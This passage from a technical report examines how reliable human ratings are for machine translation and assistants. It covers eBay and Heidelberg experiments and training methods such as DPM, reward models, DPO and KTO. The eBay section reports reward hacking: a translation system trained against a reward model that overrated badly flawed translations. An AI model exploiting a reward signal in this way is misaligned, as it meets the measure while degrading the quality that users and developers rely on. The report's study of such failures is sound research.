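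Removing inconsistent raters had the largest effect in 2018, but it meant discarding half the people who rated single translations and nine of the 14 who judged pairs. We can compare the gain with the loss using the formula for averaged ratings from the eBay audit, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, filtering raises the reliability of the averaged standardised ratings from 0.86 with all 16 people to 0.89 with the best eight. For pairs, filtering lowers reliability from 0.81 to 0.76. The remaining raters agree more with each other, but there are fewer of them to average out the noise. This may be partly why Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler got no significant further improvement in translation from the filtered ratings.

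Filtering makes more sense early on. A company can give recruits a short trial with repeated items, then pay only the consistent ones to continue. But any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' consistency in the PluriHarms dataset varied along a continuous range, with no separate groups of good and bad annotators.

The most consistent raters may also have similar tastes, or apply a simple rule such as "fewer grammar mistakes is better". A person who weighs accuracy, tone and context may be less consistent but give more useful ratings. Before excluding less consistent raters, a company should check what they have in common, as it should before excluding suspected trolls.

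Removing disputed items raises agreement almost by definition, but it can also remove the errors that matter most. One of the most disputed translations in 2018 was "Find out how you would survive." It is fluent and correctly translates the first sentence of the original, but it omits the second, about players keeping habits they had learned in a game. A company would want to know about that omission even if its raters couldn't agree on how many points to deduct.

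### Scores or choices between pairs

Different people did the two tasks in 2018, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect of the format. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The table shows alpha for their agreement on which of two translations was better.

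| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing a translation hardly improved agreement, which fits the 2018 result. Seeing both translations helped more when the translators also had to mark errors, perhaps because they noticed a mistake in one and then looked for it in the other. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations and produced nearly the same system rankings. The comparison is imperfect because the translators marked the single translations in 2023 and did the other tasks in 2024.

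A company can also show several outputs at once and ask for a score for each. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score them from 0 to 100. When translators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. Translators did not become more consistent with themselves, and a translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one appeared beside it.

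In a study of legal documents, choosing between pairs of answers worked much better than scoring them with a checklist. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared two answers or scored each with a detailed checklist. Their choices favoured the answer meant to be better 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the checklist scores. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a choice and 4.7 minutes to complete a checklist.

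However, the better answers were also longer. The researchers had lawyers judge pairs with the length difference reversed, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, the choices would have favoured the better answer only about 56% of the time. That effect may not all be bias, because a thorough legal answer may need to be long, and length may have helped the checklist scores too. The 2018 experiment avoided the problem by matching the lengths in advance.

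Experts on Chinese painting also agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts rate paintings from one to five and compare them in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. To rank 50 paintings on one quality, each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. But an ordinary user would not make hundreds of comparisons, and results for paintings may not apply to text.

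These studies disagree partly because they compared choices against different alternatives. The lawyers' checklists split quality into many small criteria, and answers of different quality scored the same on about three-quarters of them. A single overall rating, as in the 2018 experiment, might have done better. The studies also measured different things. In the lawyers' study, the researchers knew which answer should be better, so they could test validity, while Song and colleagues measured only whether translators agreed.

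Choices become unstable when the two outputs are nearly equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same assistant answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent where they had first called one answer only slightly better, so the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test their models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges. GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten, but it still chose a better answer when asked to compare them, and often changed its choice when asked again.

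Offering a tie means raters don't have to pick a side, but they differ in how readily they use it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used five annotators, and in 63% of the disagreements between them, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. Analysts should therefore report agreement with and without ties.

Choices also leave out how good the outputs are and how much the difference matters. A bad translation can win if the other one is worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one answer that corrects dangerous medical advice and another that fixes a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so each counts as one win. They asked people how much they would pay for each improvement, which took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. No one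 actually paid, so the amounts show relative importance rather than what people would really spend.

The AI company Cohere collects both scores and comparisons. According to *Command A* (2025), annotators first score two answers separately from one to five, then say which is better and whether it is much or slightly better. The scores let the company track quality over time, and the comparisons help separate answers with the same score. For a live product, it seems sensible to use scores for routine monitoring and add comparisons when two versions are hard to tell apart.

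### What a live product can copy

Clear labels are the easiest improvement to copy. Zouhar and colleagues defined each part of their scale by what a reader could do with the translation. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision. In a smaller test that showed one translation at a time, these labels, a tutorial and a clearer scale reduced the average difference between two translators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the work took about 11% longer. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

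Customers won't read a page of guidelines, but they can read five short labels. For shoppers who see translated product titles and don't know the original language, the labels could be:

| Stars | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | I can't tell what the product is |
| 2 | I can guess what it is, but important details are unclear |
| 3 | I understand it after reading it twice |
| 4 | Easy to understand, but oddly worded |
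| 5 | Reads as if a local seller wrote it |

These invented labels ask only about things a shopper can judge.

Most of the other methods require a panel of real users who are paid to rate regularly. Each of 100 panel members could rate ten outputs a week from their own use of the product, plus five that everyone rates, for a total of 20 shared outputs after a month. The company can use the shared outputs to measure how strict each person is and standardise their other ratings, without mistaking a difficult task for a harsh rater.

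Panel members should rate outputs they requested themselves, because outsiders may not know what a user wanted. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed on 94% of comparisons with the original prompts, but on only 40% when the prompts included an individual user's requirements. The second figure is very uncertain because the sample was small, but it suggests that adding more outside judges won't always replace the user's own opinion.

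The company can test consistency by showing some shared outputs again a week or two later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with people who rated how similar two answers were, repeating pairs after a substantial delay with the answers in reverse order. People gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. With so few repeats, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so a handful of changed ratings is not enough reason to dismiss a panel member.

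The same study included pairs of identical answers to check that people were paying attention, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were the highest possible similarity score. For translations, a company could use a title with half its words missing as a check. *DARC* (2026) describes check items with answers agreed in advance and allows raters to differ from those answers by one point on a ten-point scale. Failing such a check is a better reason to exclude someone than having unusual taste.

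If the panel compares several versions of a system, the same person should rate every version's output for a given input. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies using ratings by professional translators. For English-to-German translation, this arrangement roughly doubled the chance that a second study would confirm the differences found in the first. It also made standardising less important, because a strict rater lowers every version's score equally.

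People who join a panel may be more enthusiastic about the product than other customers, and rating every week may make them more critical. The company should therefore periodically compare their ratings with those from randomly chosen users.

### How many ratings each output needs

The Spearman–Brown formula also gives the number of ratings needed for a target reliability. If one rating has a reliability of *R*<sub>1</sub> and the target is *R*, the number is

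$$k=\frac{R}{1-R}\times\frac{1-R_1}{R_1}$$

rounded up. For the standardised five-point ratings from 2018, *R*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.282. A target of 0.8 requires 4 × 2.55 = 10.2 ratings, so the company needs 11 per output.

| Ratings from 2018 | Reliability of one rating | Needed for 0.7 | Needed for 0.8 | Needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.231 | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Five points, standardised | 0.282 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
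| Five points, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Filtering requires more raters than the last row suggests. Since half the raters failed the consistency test, a company would have to recruit about eight people to find four consistent ones.

These numbers are far beyond what volunteers provide, but they are realistic for a panel of 100 people who rate the same outputs. Other kinds of material need similar numbers. In *SCRIBE* (2026), reaching a reliability of 0.9 took about 14 raters per item when people judged items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judged them in context.

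A company has to estimate *R*<sub>1</sub> in a pilot study, and a small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate. *PainterBench* (2026), which collects ratings of drawings, aims for a reliability of at least 0.75. With the number of ratings it chose, its best estimate of reliability for creativity is 0.85, and the lower end of the estimate is 0.76. This example suggests collecting enough ratings for the lower end to meet the target, which protects against a pilot that overestimates *R*<sub>1</sub>.

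The formula assumes that new raters are as reliable as the old ones and agree with them equally well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) therefore treats the result as an upper bound when its judges differ from one another. More ratings also can't remove a bias that all raters share, so a reliable average can still be biased. In Narayanan's comparison of news summaries, the crowdworkers' average coherence score was more reliable than the experts' only because there were more crowdworkers. A single crowdworker's score had a reliability of 0.49, compared with 0.56 for a single expert's.

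A company needs many ratings per output only if it cares about individual outputs, for example to audit an automatic judge or build a set of trusted examples. To rank versions of a system, it can often learn more by rating more outputs. Riley and colleagues found that rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice. They used trained professional raters and caution that the advice may not suit raters without that experience. They also cite earlier work in which crowdworkers' scores for individual translations became accurate only with at least 15 ratings per translation. This is close to the 14 ratings that the 2018 students would need for a reliability of 0.8.

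## Training a translation system on logged ratings

A company can use its log of rated translations to train a new version of its system. The easiest method is to train the system to reproduce the translations that users rated highly. The company can also weight every logged translation by its rating, or train a reward model to score translations that no user has seen. In 2018 eBay tried all three methods with its shoppers' star ratings, and Kreutzer and colleagues ran control experiments to find out whether the ratings themselves made any difference.

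### Copying the best-rated translations

This method treats highly rated translations as if a human translator had written them. The company discards everything below a threshold, such as five stars, and continues ordinary training on the rest by maximising

$$\sum_{s:\,r_s\ge c}\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s)$$

where *x<sub>s</sub>* is an original title, *y<sub>s</sub>* its logged translation, *r<sub>s</sub>* the rating and *c* the threshold. The low ratings affect only which titles the company leaves out.

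eBay also used a stronger version called MIX. The system writes five translations of its own for each title, and training shifts probability towards those that most resemble the logged one:

$$\lambda\sum_s\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s)+\sum_s\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x_s)}q_\theta(\tilde y\mid x_s)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(\tilde y,y_s)$$

Here *S*(*x<sub>s</sub>*) is the set of five translations, *q<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability of each one relative to the other four, and *λ* sets the weight given to copying the logged translation. That translation takes the place of a human reference, so the system also learns the mistakes in it.

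### Weighting every logged translation

A five-star threshold treats a four-star translation like a one-star translation. Off-policy methods use the ratings themselves, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The standard formula gives more weight to translations that the logging system rarely showed:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

*p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the new system produces the translation, and *μ* is the probability that the logging system showed it. Weighting each rating by 1/*μ* follows the same idea as weighting by response propensity, but it corrects for which translations the system showed rather than which users replied. In the earlier battery example, each rating of "lasts up to 12 hours" gets a weight of 1 / 0.05, or 20, and each rating of "holds up to 12 hours" gets a weight of 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7.

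Most translation services always show the translation that their system considers best. Every *μ* is then 1, and the formula becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, call this Deterministic Propensity Matching (DPM). In theory, a log with only one translation of each sentence is a poor basis for learning, but they suggest that the variety of sentences partly makes up for this. For example, a system might translate "case" as "funda" in one product title and "caja" in another, and the ratings could then show which word suits which product.

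### How the simple formula favours bad translations

Suppose the log contains two translated titles. Users gave five stars, a reward of 1, to "Funda de piel" as a translation of "Leather case". They gave two stars, a reward of 0.25, to "Chaqueta de muelle" as a translation of "Spring jacket", because "muelle" means a metal spring. The new system gives each translation a probability of 0.4. This is much higher than for most real titles, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

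| Change to the system | Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Simple formula | Reweighted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Bad translation more likely | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both certain | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Bad translation less likely | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Good translation unlikely, bad one impossible | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 |

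With the simple formula, making the bad translation more likely raises the score, because its reward of 0.25 is still positive. The two translations belong to different originals, so making one more likely doesn't make the other less likely, and the score is highest when the system is certain to produce both. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that the same happens with any log. Dividing by *μ* doesn't prevent it.

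The solution is to divide by the total probability of the logged translations:

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

This is an average of the ratings, weighted by how likely the new system is to produce each translation. Making the bad translation more likely now lowers the average from 0.63 to 0.50, and making everything more likely gains nothing.

Calculating the total over the whole log would take too much memory with a neural network, so eBay calculated it over batches of 30 titles. In its reports, eBay calls this reweighted version simply "DPM". eBay also adjusted for length, because long titles have much lower probabilities than short ones and would otherwise hardly count. If a system gives every word a probability of 0.8, a three-word title has a probability of 0.51 and a ten-word title 0.11. Using the geometric mean of the word probabilities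 gives both titles a value of 0.8.

As the last row of the table shows, a system can still get a perfect score while almost never producing the good translation, as long as it never produces the bad one. In a larger log, even four-star translations would lower the average, so training could push their probability towards zero. Engineers can limit this effect by stopping training when the system no longer improves on a separate set of translations.

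Another precaution is to subtract the average rating from each rating, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) recommend in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. The average of the two ratings above is 0.625, so they become 0.375 and -0.375, and even the simple formula then favours making the bad translation less likely. eBay did this in all its off-policy training.

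### Adding a reward model

Making "Chaqueta de muelle" less likely doesn't tell the system what to write instead. The probability could go to the correct "Chaqueta de primavera" or to something worse. The doubly controlled objective uses a reward model, *r̂*, to score the alternatives:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)\,\bar p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{y\in S(x_i)}\hat r(x_i,y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x_i)\Bigr]$$

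Here *p̄<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability divided by the batch total, as above. The first part of the formula corrects the reward model where a user rating exists. If the model predicts 0.4 for "Chaqueta de muelle" and users gave it 0.25, the correction is -0.15. The second part rewards the system for translations that the reward model scores highly. If the model predicts 0.9 for "Chaqueta de primavera", training can make that translation more probable even though no user has rated it.

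Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these methods with BLEU scores in place of ratings. A phrase-based system, an older kind that doesn't use neural networks, translated 122,000 German sentences from TED talks into English. Training on the log raised BLEU from 22.76 to 23.43 with reweighted DPM and to 24.17 with the doubly controlled objective. A variant that also adjusted the reward model's influence reached 24.78, not far below the 25.58 for a system tuned on human translations. The gains were similar when the logging system chose translations at random, so always choosing its top-ranked translation did little harm in this test.

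### Training the reward model

With stars or other numerical ratings, engineers usually train the reward model by regression. They minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings:

$$L_{\text{regression}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)^2$$

If the ratings are 1 and 0.25 and the predictions are 0.8 and 0.35, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the loss is 0.025.

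When raters choose between two translations, engineers can use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first:

$$\hat P(y^1\succ y^2)=\frac{e^{\hat r(y^1)}}{e^{\hat r(y^1)}+e^{\hat r(y^2)}}$$

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 73%. If *Q* is the share of raters who chose the first translation, the loss for the pair is

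$$L_{\text{pair}}=-Q\log\hat P(y^1\succ y^2)-(1-Q)\log\hat P(y^2\succ y^1)$$

If seven out of ten raters chose the first translation, the loss is lowest when its score is about 0.85 higher than the second's. The loss depends only on this difference, so scores of 10.85 and 10 would fit as well as 0.85 and 0.

eBay's reward model had trouble learning from stars. On titles it hadn't seen in training, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with the shoppers' average ratings. The same kind of model, trained to predict BLEU scores, reached 0.87. More than half of the rated titles had five stars, and a model that minimises squared error on such inconsistent ratings tends to predict something close to the average for every title.

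### What eBay's ratings contributed

eBay started with an English-to-Spanish system that had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, including parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles, but no product titles. The rated translations came from a different system, the one running on eBay's site. The table shows how well each new version translated 1,000 test titles.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
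| None | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM, real ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM, shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Plain copying, all rated titles | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| MIX, all rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| MIX, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| MIX, random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

For the shuffled version, the researchers gave each title another title's rating. This version also scored 28.19 BLEU, so DPM learned nothing useful from the real ratings.

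The doubly controlled version shows reward hacking. The reward model scored this version's translations higher than the original system's, but BLEU hardly changed and TER became much worse. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overestimated the quality of translations with serious errors.

Training the system to reproduce title translations rated five stars raised its score by almost six BLEU points, but training on a random subset gave a result within 0.19 points of that, which is not a significant difference. Using all the titles gave the highest score. The improvement therefore came from training on translated product titles, whatever their ratings.

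That exposure was valuable partly because the translations from eBay's existing system were good training data. Training on its logged titles without using the ratings reached 31.98 BLEU, while training on about 62,000 human translations of titles reached 31.72. If nearly all the logged titles were worth copying, filtering them with even perfect ratings would have removed few harmful examples. The random subset was also a weak comparison, since 55% of its titles had five stars. Comparing the five-star titles with an equal number of low-rated ones would have tested the ratings better.

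DPM used the same titles but did not get this benefit. It made titles with below-average ratings less likely, and it changed the system in much smaller steps than copying did.

To check that DPM could work, the researchers replaced the stars with BLEU scores. DPM then reached 30.19 BLEU, compared with 28.20 when they shuffled the scores, and the doubly controlled version reached 31.11. This suggests that the shoppers' ratings were the problem. However, the translations in this test came from the system they were training, while the shoppers had rated another system's translations. That difference may also have made the real task harder.

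Before a company credits an improvement to its users' ratings, it should run two controls, one with shuffled ratings and one with a random subset. Each requires only an extra round of training.

### What the search queries added

eBay had better results with an implicit signal from product searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, eBay stored the query with the title. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and the title called the lock a "cerradura", the query suggested a better word.

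After removing cases where the query's translation was probably at fault, the researchers were left with 164,065 titles. They rewarded the system for each word that matched the query, allowing for small differences in spelling. They kept plain copying in the training because otherwise the system would have learned to write only the query words.

| System | BLEU | TER | Query words found in the title |
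|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46.0% |
| MIX, titles from searches | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.2% |
| Rewards for matching words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.1% |

Most of this improvement also came from exposure to product titles. MIX raised the share of query words from 46% to 63% without rewarding matches, and adding the reward raised it another five percentage points. The reward added only 0.13 BLEU, although TER improved by about one point.

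The reward did improve some word choices. The trained system translated "drill" as "taladro" instead of "perforadora", and the drill's "attachment" as "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. But it also translated the "foundation" in a make-up title as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. A word-by-word reward can identify mistakes more directly than a star rating, but it covers only the words that shoppers search for.

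Training on marked words can help even when some of the marks are wrong. Petrushkov and colleagues simulated users who marked the correct parts of translations, and the system benefited with 10% or 25% of the marked words wrong. With 50% wrong, it scored 35.6 BLEU, the same as when it trained on its own translations of product text without feedback. That score was still 2.9 points higher than before this training, so exposure to product text can help even without a better system to copy.

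### The Heidelberg experiment

The students in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* had rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used these ratings to adapt a general German-to-English system to the talks. They standardised each student's ratings, averaged the standardised ratings for each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

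The researchers then trained the system either directly on the 800 rated translations, with reweighted DPM, or on the scores of a reward model. In the second method, the system generated five new translations of each sentence, and reinforcement learning made those with high scores more likely. The researchers kept the system close to its most probable translations because the reward model might score unusual ones inaccurately. For comparison, they repeated the training with simulated ratings, calculated from BLEU or a similar score.

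| Training | BLEU with students' ratings | BLEU with simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Direct weighting | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from choices between pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from five-point ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model from the 8 most consistent students' ratings | 28.1 | – |

All the improvements over the original system were significant. The reward model probably did better than direct weighting because it could score any number of new translations, whereas direct weighting had only 800 examples to learn from. Human translations would still have been much more useful, adding as many as seven BLEU points.

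The researchers used much more data than one rating for each of the 800 translations. Sixteen students each gave 1,000 ratings, including repeats, for a total of 16,000. The reward model also learned from 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores. The researchers created these from 10,000 general German sentences with human translations, and about 80% of the model's training batches came from them. They don't report how well the reward model would have done with these translations alone.

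The paper doesn't report a test with shuffled ratings either. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings, how much from the extra BLEU scores and how much from exposure to TED talk sentences.

### Could exposure explain the Heidelberg gain?

Researchers disagree about whether rewards cause the gains from reinforcement learning in translation. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that the training mostly tries words to which the system already assigns high probability, rarely finds better ones, and mainly raises the probability of the system's current choices. In the paper's experiments, giving every translation the same reward improved BLEU about as much as giving better translations higher rewards.

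Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found otherwise in a task much like the Heidelberg one. They adapted a general German-to-English system to TED talks, using BLEU scores as rewards. They also tried giving every translation the same reward and, separately, training the system on its own translations. Both methods expose the system to the talks but give it no information about which translations are good.

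| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Own translations, no reward | At most 20.45 |
| Same reward for every translation | About 20.44 |
| BLEU as reward | 22.62 |
| BLEU as reward, minus the average reward | 24.53 |
| Human translations | 29.38 |

Exposure alone produced almost no improvement here, so it is a less likely explanation for the Heidelberg gain. Subtracting the average reward nearly doubled the improvement, because the system could then learn which translations to avoid as well as which to prefer. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer started with a system already trained on TED talks, rewards added at most about half a point. This may explain the disagreement, since a system can learn little from rewards on material it already handles well.

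The eBay experiments showed the opposite effect of exposure, and Petrushkov and colleagues' system improved when trained on its own translations. The effect evidently depends on the texts and the system, so a company can't rely on another study's controls.

### Did reliable ratings make the difference?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler conclude that more reliable ratings produce a better reward model, and through it a better translation system. Their success after eBay's failure fits this explanation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways:

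| | eBay | Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Shoppers | Students who knew both languages |
| Texts | Product titles | Sentences from TED talks |
| Rated translations | 69,412 | 800 |
| Ratings per translation | About 2 on average | At least 16 |
| Extra data for the reward model | None | 90,000 translations with BLEU scores |
| Most successful use of the ratings | None better than ignoring them | Reward model scores new translations |

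The two teams' results are easiest to compare for direct weighting, because both teams used nearly the same formula. BLEU fell by 0.2 points with the shoppers' ratings and rose by 0.5 points with the students' ratings. This supports the view that the ratings matter, but the students' ratings were probably more valid as well as more reliable.

The students' ratings also worked almost as well as the simulated ones, which contained no human inconsistency. After the researchers averaged 16 people's ratings, the remaining noise apparently had very little effect.

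Using only the most consistent students' ratings left BLEU at 28.1. This is weak evidence against the reliability explanation, because filtering made the averaged ratings only slightly more reliable.

The advantage of five-point ratings over choices between pairs is also hard to attribute to reliability, because the same gap appeared with simulated ratings, which involved no raters who could disagree. However, the simulated choices were weak by design, because a translation with a BLEU score of 0.5 had only a 55% chance of being chosen over one with 0.3. The students who chose between pairs also made only 7,000 judgements, compared with 16,000 ratings.

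A better test would change only the reliability of the ratings. Researchers could train one reward model on a single random rating of each of the 800 translations, another on the average of four ratings and a third on the average of all 16. If BLEU increased with the number of ratings, reliability would be the likely cause. Training a fourth model on shuffled ratings would show what the extra data contributed. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published the ratings, so others could run this test without recruiting new raters.

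### Ratings of deployed translation since 2018

The eBay and Heidelberg results date from 2018, and both teams used systems that are now obsolete. Little has become public since about training a deployed translation service on its users' ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues planned to update eBay's system regularly with batches of user behaviour, but they reported only tests on stored data. Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence wrote that companies used such logs mainly for one-off evaluations and that learning from real human feedback was "scarcely researched".

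Research on rewards for translation has since turned to automatic quality scores. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) explores using quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a human reference, as a reward model. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) uses automatic scores to build a set of preferences between translations. These scores can be computed for any translation, which avoids the shortage of ratings. But the models that produce them are usually trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so the scores may miss what a service's users care about.

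Google's research team used several such scores to train its entry for a 2025 translation competition. In *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025*, Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) found that changing the combination of reward models made translations more literal or more creative. They chose the creative version as their main entry, despite the risk of lower accuracy, and say the best balance depends partly on users' preferences. Separate ratings of accuracy and creativity, from users able to judge both, could help find that balance.

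Google still collects ratings of Translate. When Google (2024) announced the closure of its correction tool, Contribute, it didn't say whether it trains Translate on the remaining feedback or with what results.

Online shops can also test translation systems without asking customers to rate the translations. *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a new translation model for Alibaba's shopping site. Experts rated its translations on a five-point scale before the company tested it on customers. The live test measured clicks, purchases and sales.

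Facebook has patented a way to use ratings without changing the translation system. In the patent, Huang describes a model that learns from users' ratings to predict whether a translation is good enough to show. The model can weight each rating according to the user's fluency. Translations with high scores appear automatically, and those with low scores become candidates for improvement. This model has an easier task than a reward model used in training, because the translation system doesn't learn to exploit the model's errors.

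According to Slator's *Facebook Patents Alternative to 'Expensive' BLEU*, Facebook's inventors found that people answered inconsistently when asked to "rate" a translation, the wording eBay had used, because they didn't know what standard to apply. Asking whether the translation was usable or understandable gave more consistent answers. A clearer question might have given eBay better training data from the same shoppers.

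## Training an assistant on thumbs and reactions

The usual methods for training assistants on human judgements need a choice between two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down concerns only one answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, trains the assistant on such choices without a separate reward model, by minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_w-r_l)\bigr),\qquad r=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

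Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is an answer. *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the answer's probability under the assistant in training, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The term *r* measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, with *r<sub>w</sub>* for the answer people preferred and *r<sub>l</sub>* for the one they rejected. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how quickly it levels off. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

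A thumb rates only one answer, so it supplies only half of this formula, and an answer to someone else's question can't supply the other half. If one user gave a pancake recipe a thumbs-up and another gave some tax advice a thumbs-down, the difference could come from the questions or the users as easily as from the answers. A company could ask people to choose between two answers, but that takes them more effort, and the company still couldn't use the thumbs it already has.

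### How KTO uses single ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe a method that needs only answers with the label "good" or "bad". Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point. For one rated answer, the loss is

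$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\bigr] & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\[4pt]\lambda_U\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\bigr] & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

The term *r* is the same as in DPO, and it is negative if the answer has become less likely. An *r* of 10 means that the whole answer has become about 22,000 times as likely, which in a 200-word answer is equivalent to each word becoming only about 5% more likely.

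The reference point, *z*<sub>0</sub>, is the average *r* over everything the assistant might write, so it measures how far the assistant has drifted from the frozen copy. Calculating it exactly would require the assistant to write many new answers. Engineers instead take a small batch of rated answers, match each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, and average *r* over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

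The remaining terms are settings. *β*, often 0.1, has the same role as in DPO, and *λ<sub>D</sub>* and *λ<sub>U</sub>* weight thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, respectively. The following examples use a *β* of 0.1 and weights of 1.

| Rating | Change in the assistant | *r* | *z*<sub>0</sub> | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs-up | This answer becomes more likely | 10 | 0 | 0.27 |
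| Thumbs-up | This answer and the mismatched ones become more likely | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs-down | This answer becomes less likely | -10 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Thumbs-down | This answer becomes more likely | 10 | 0 | 0.73 |

The third row shows why the formula includes *z*<sub>0</sub>. The loss doesn't improve if training makes a liked answer more likely in a way that also favours answers to unrelated questions.

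Because *σ* levels off at both ends, ratings that clash badly with the assistant's current behaviour have little influence. A thumbs-up on an answer whose *r* is 50 below the reference point has about 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as some protection against mistaken labels, such as an accidental thumbs-up on a terrible answer. But the assistant may also fail to learn from correct ratings of difficult answers.

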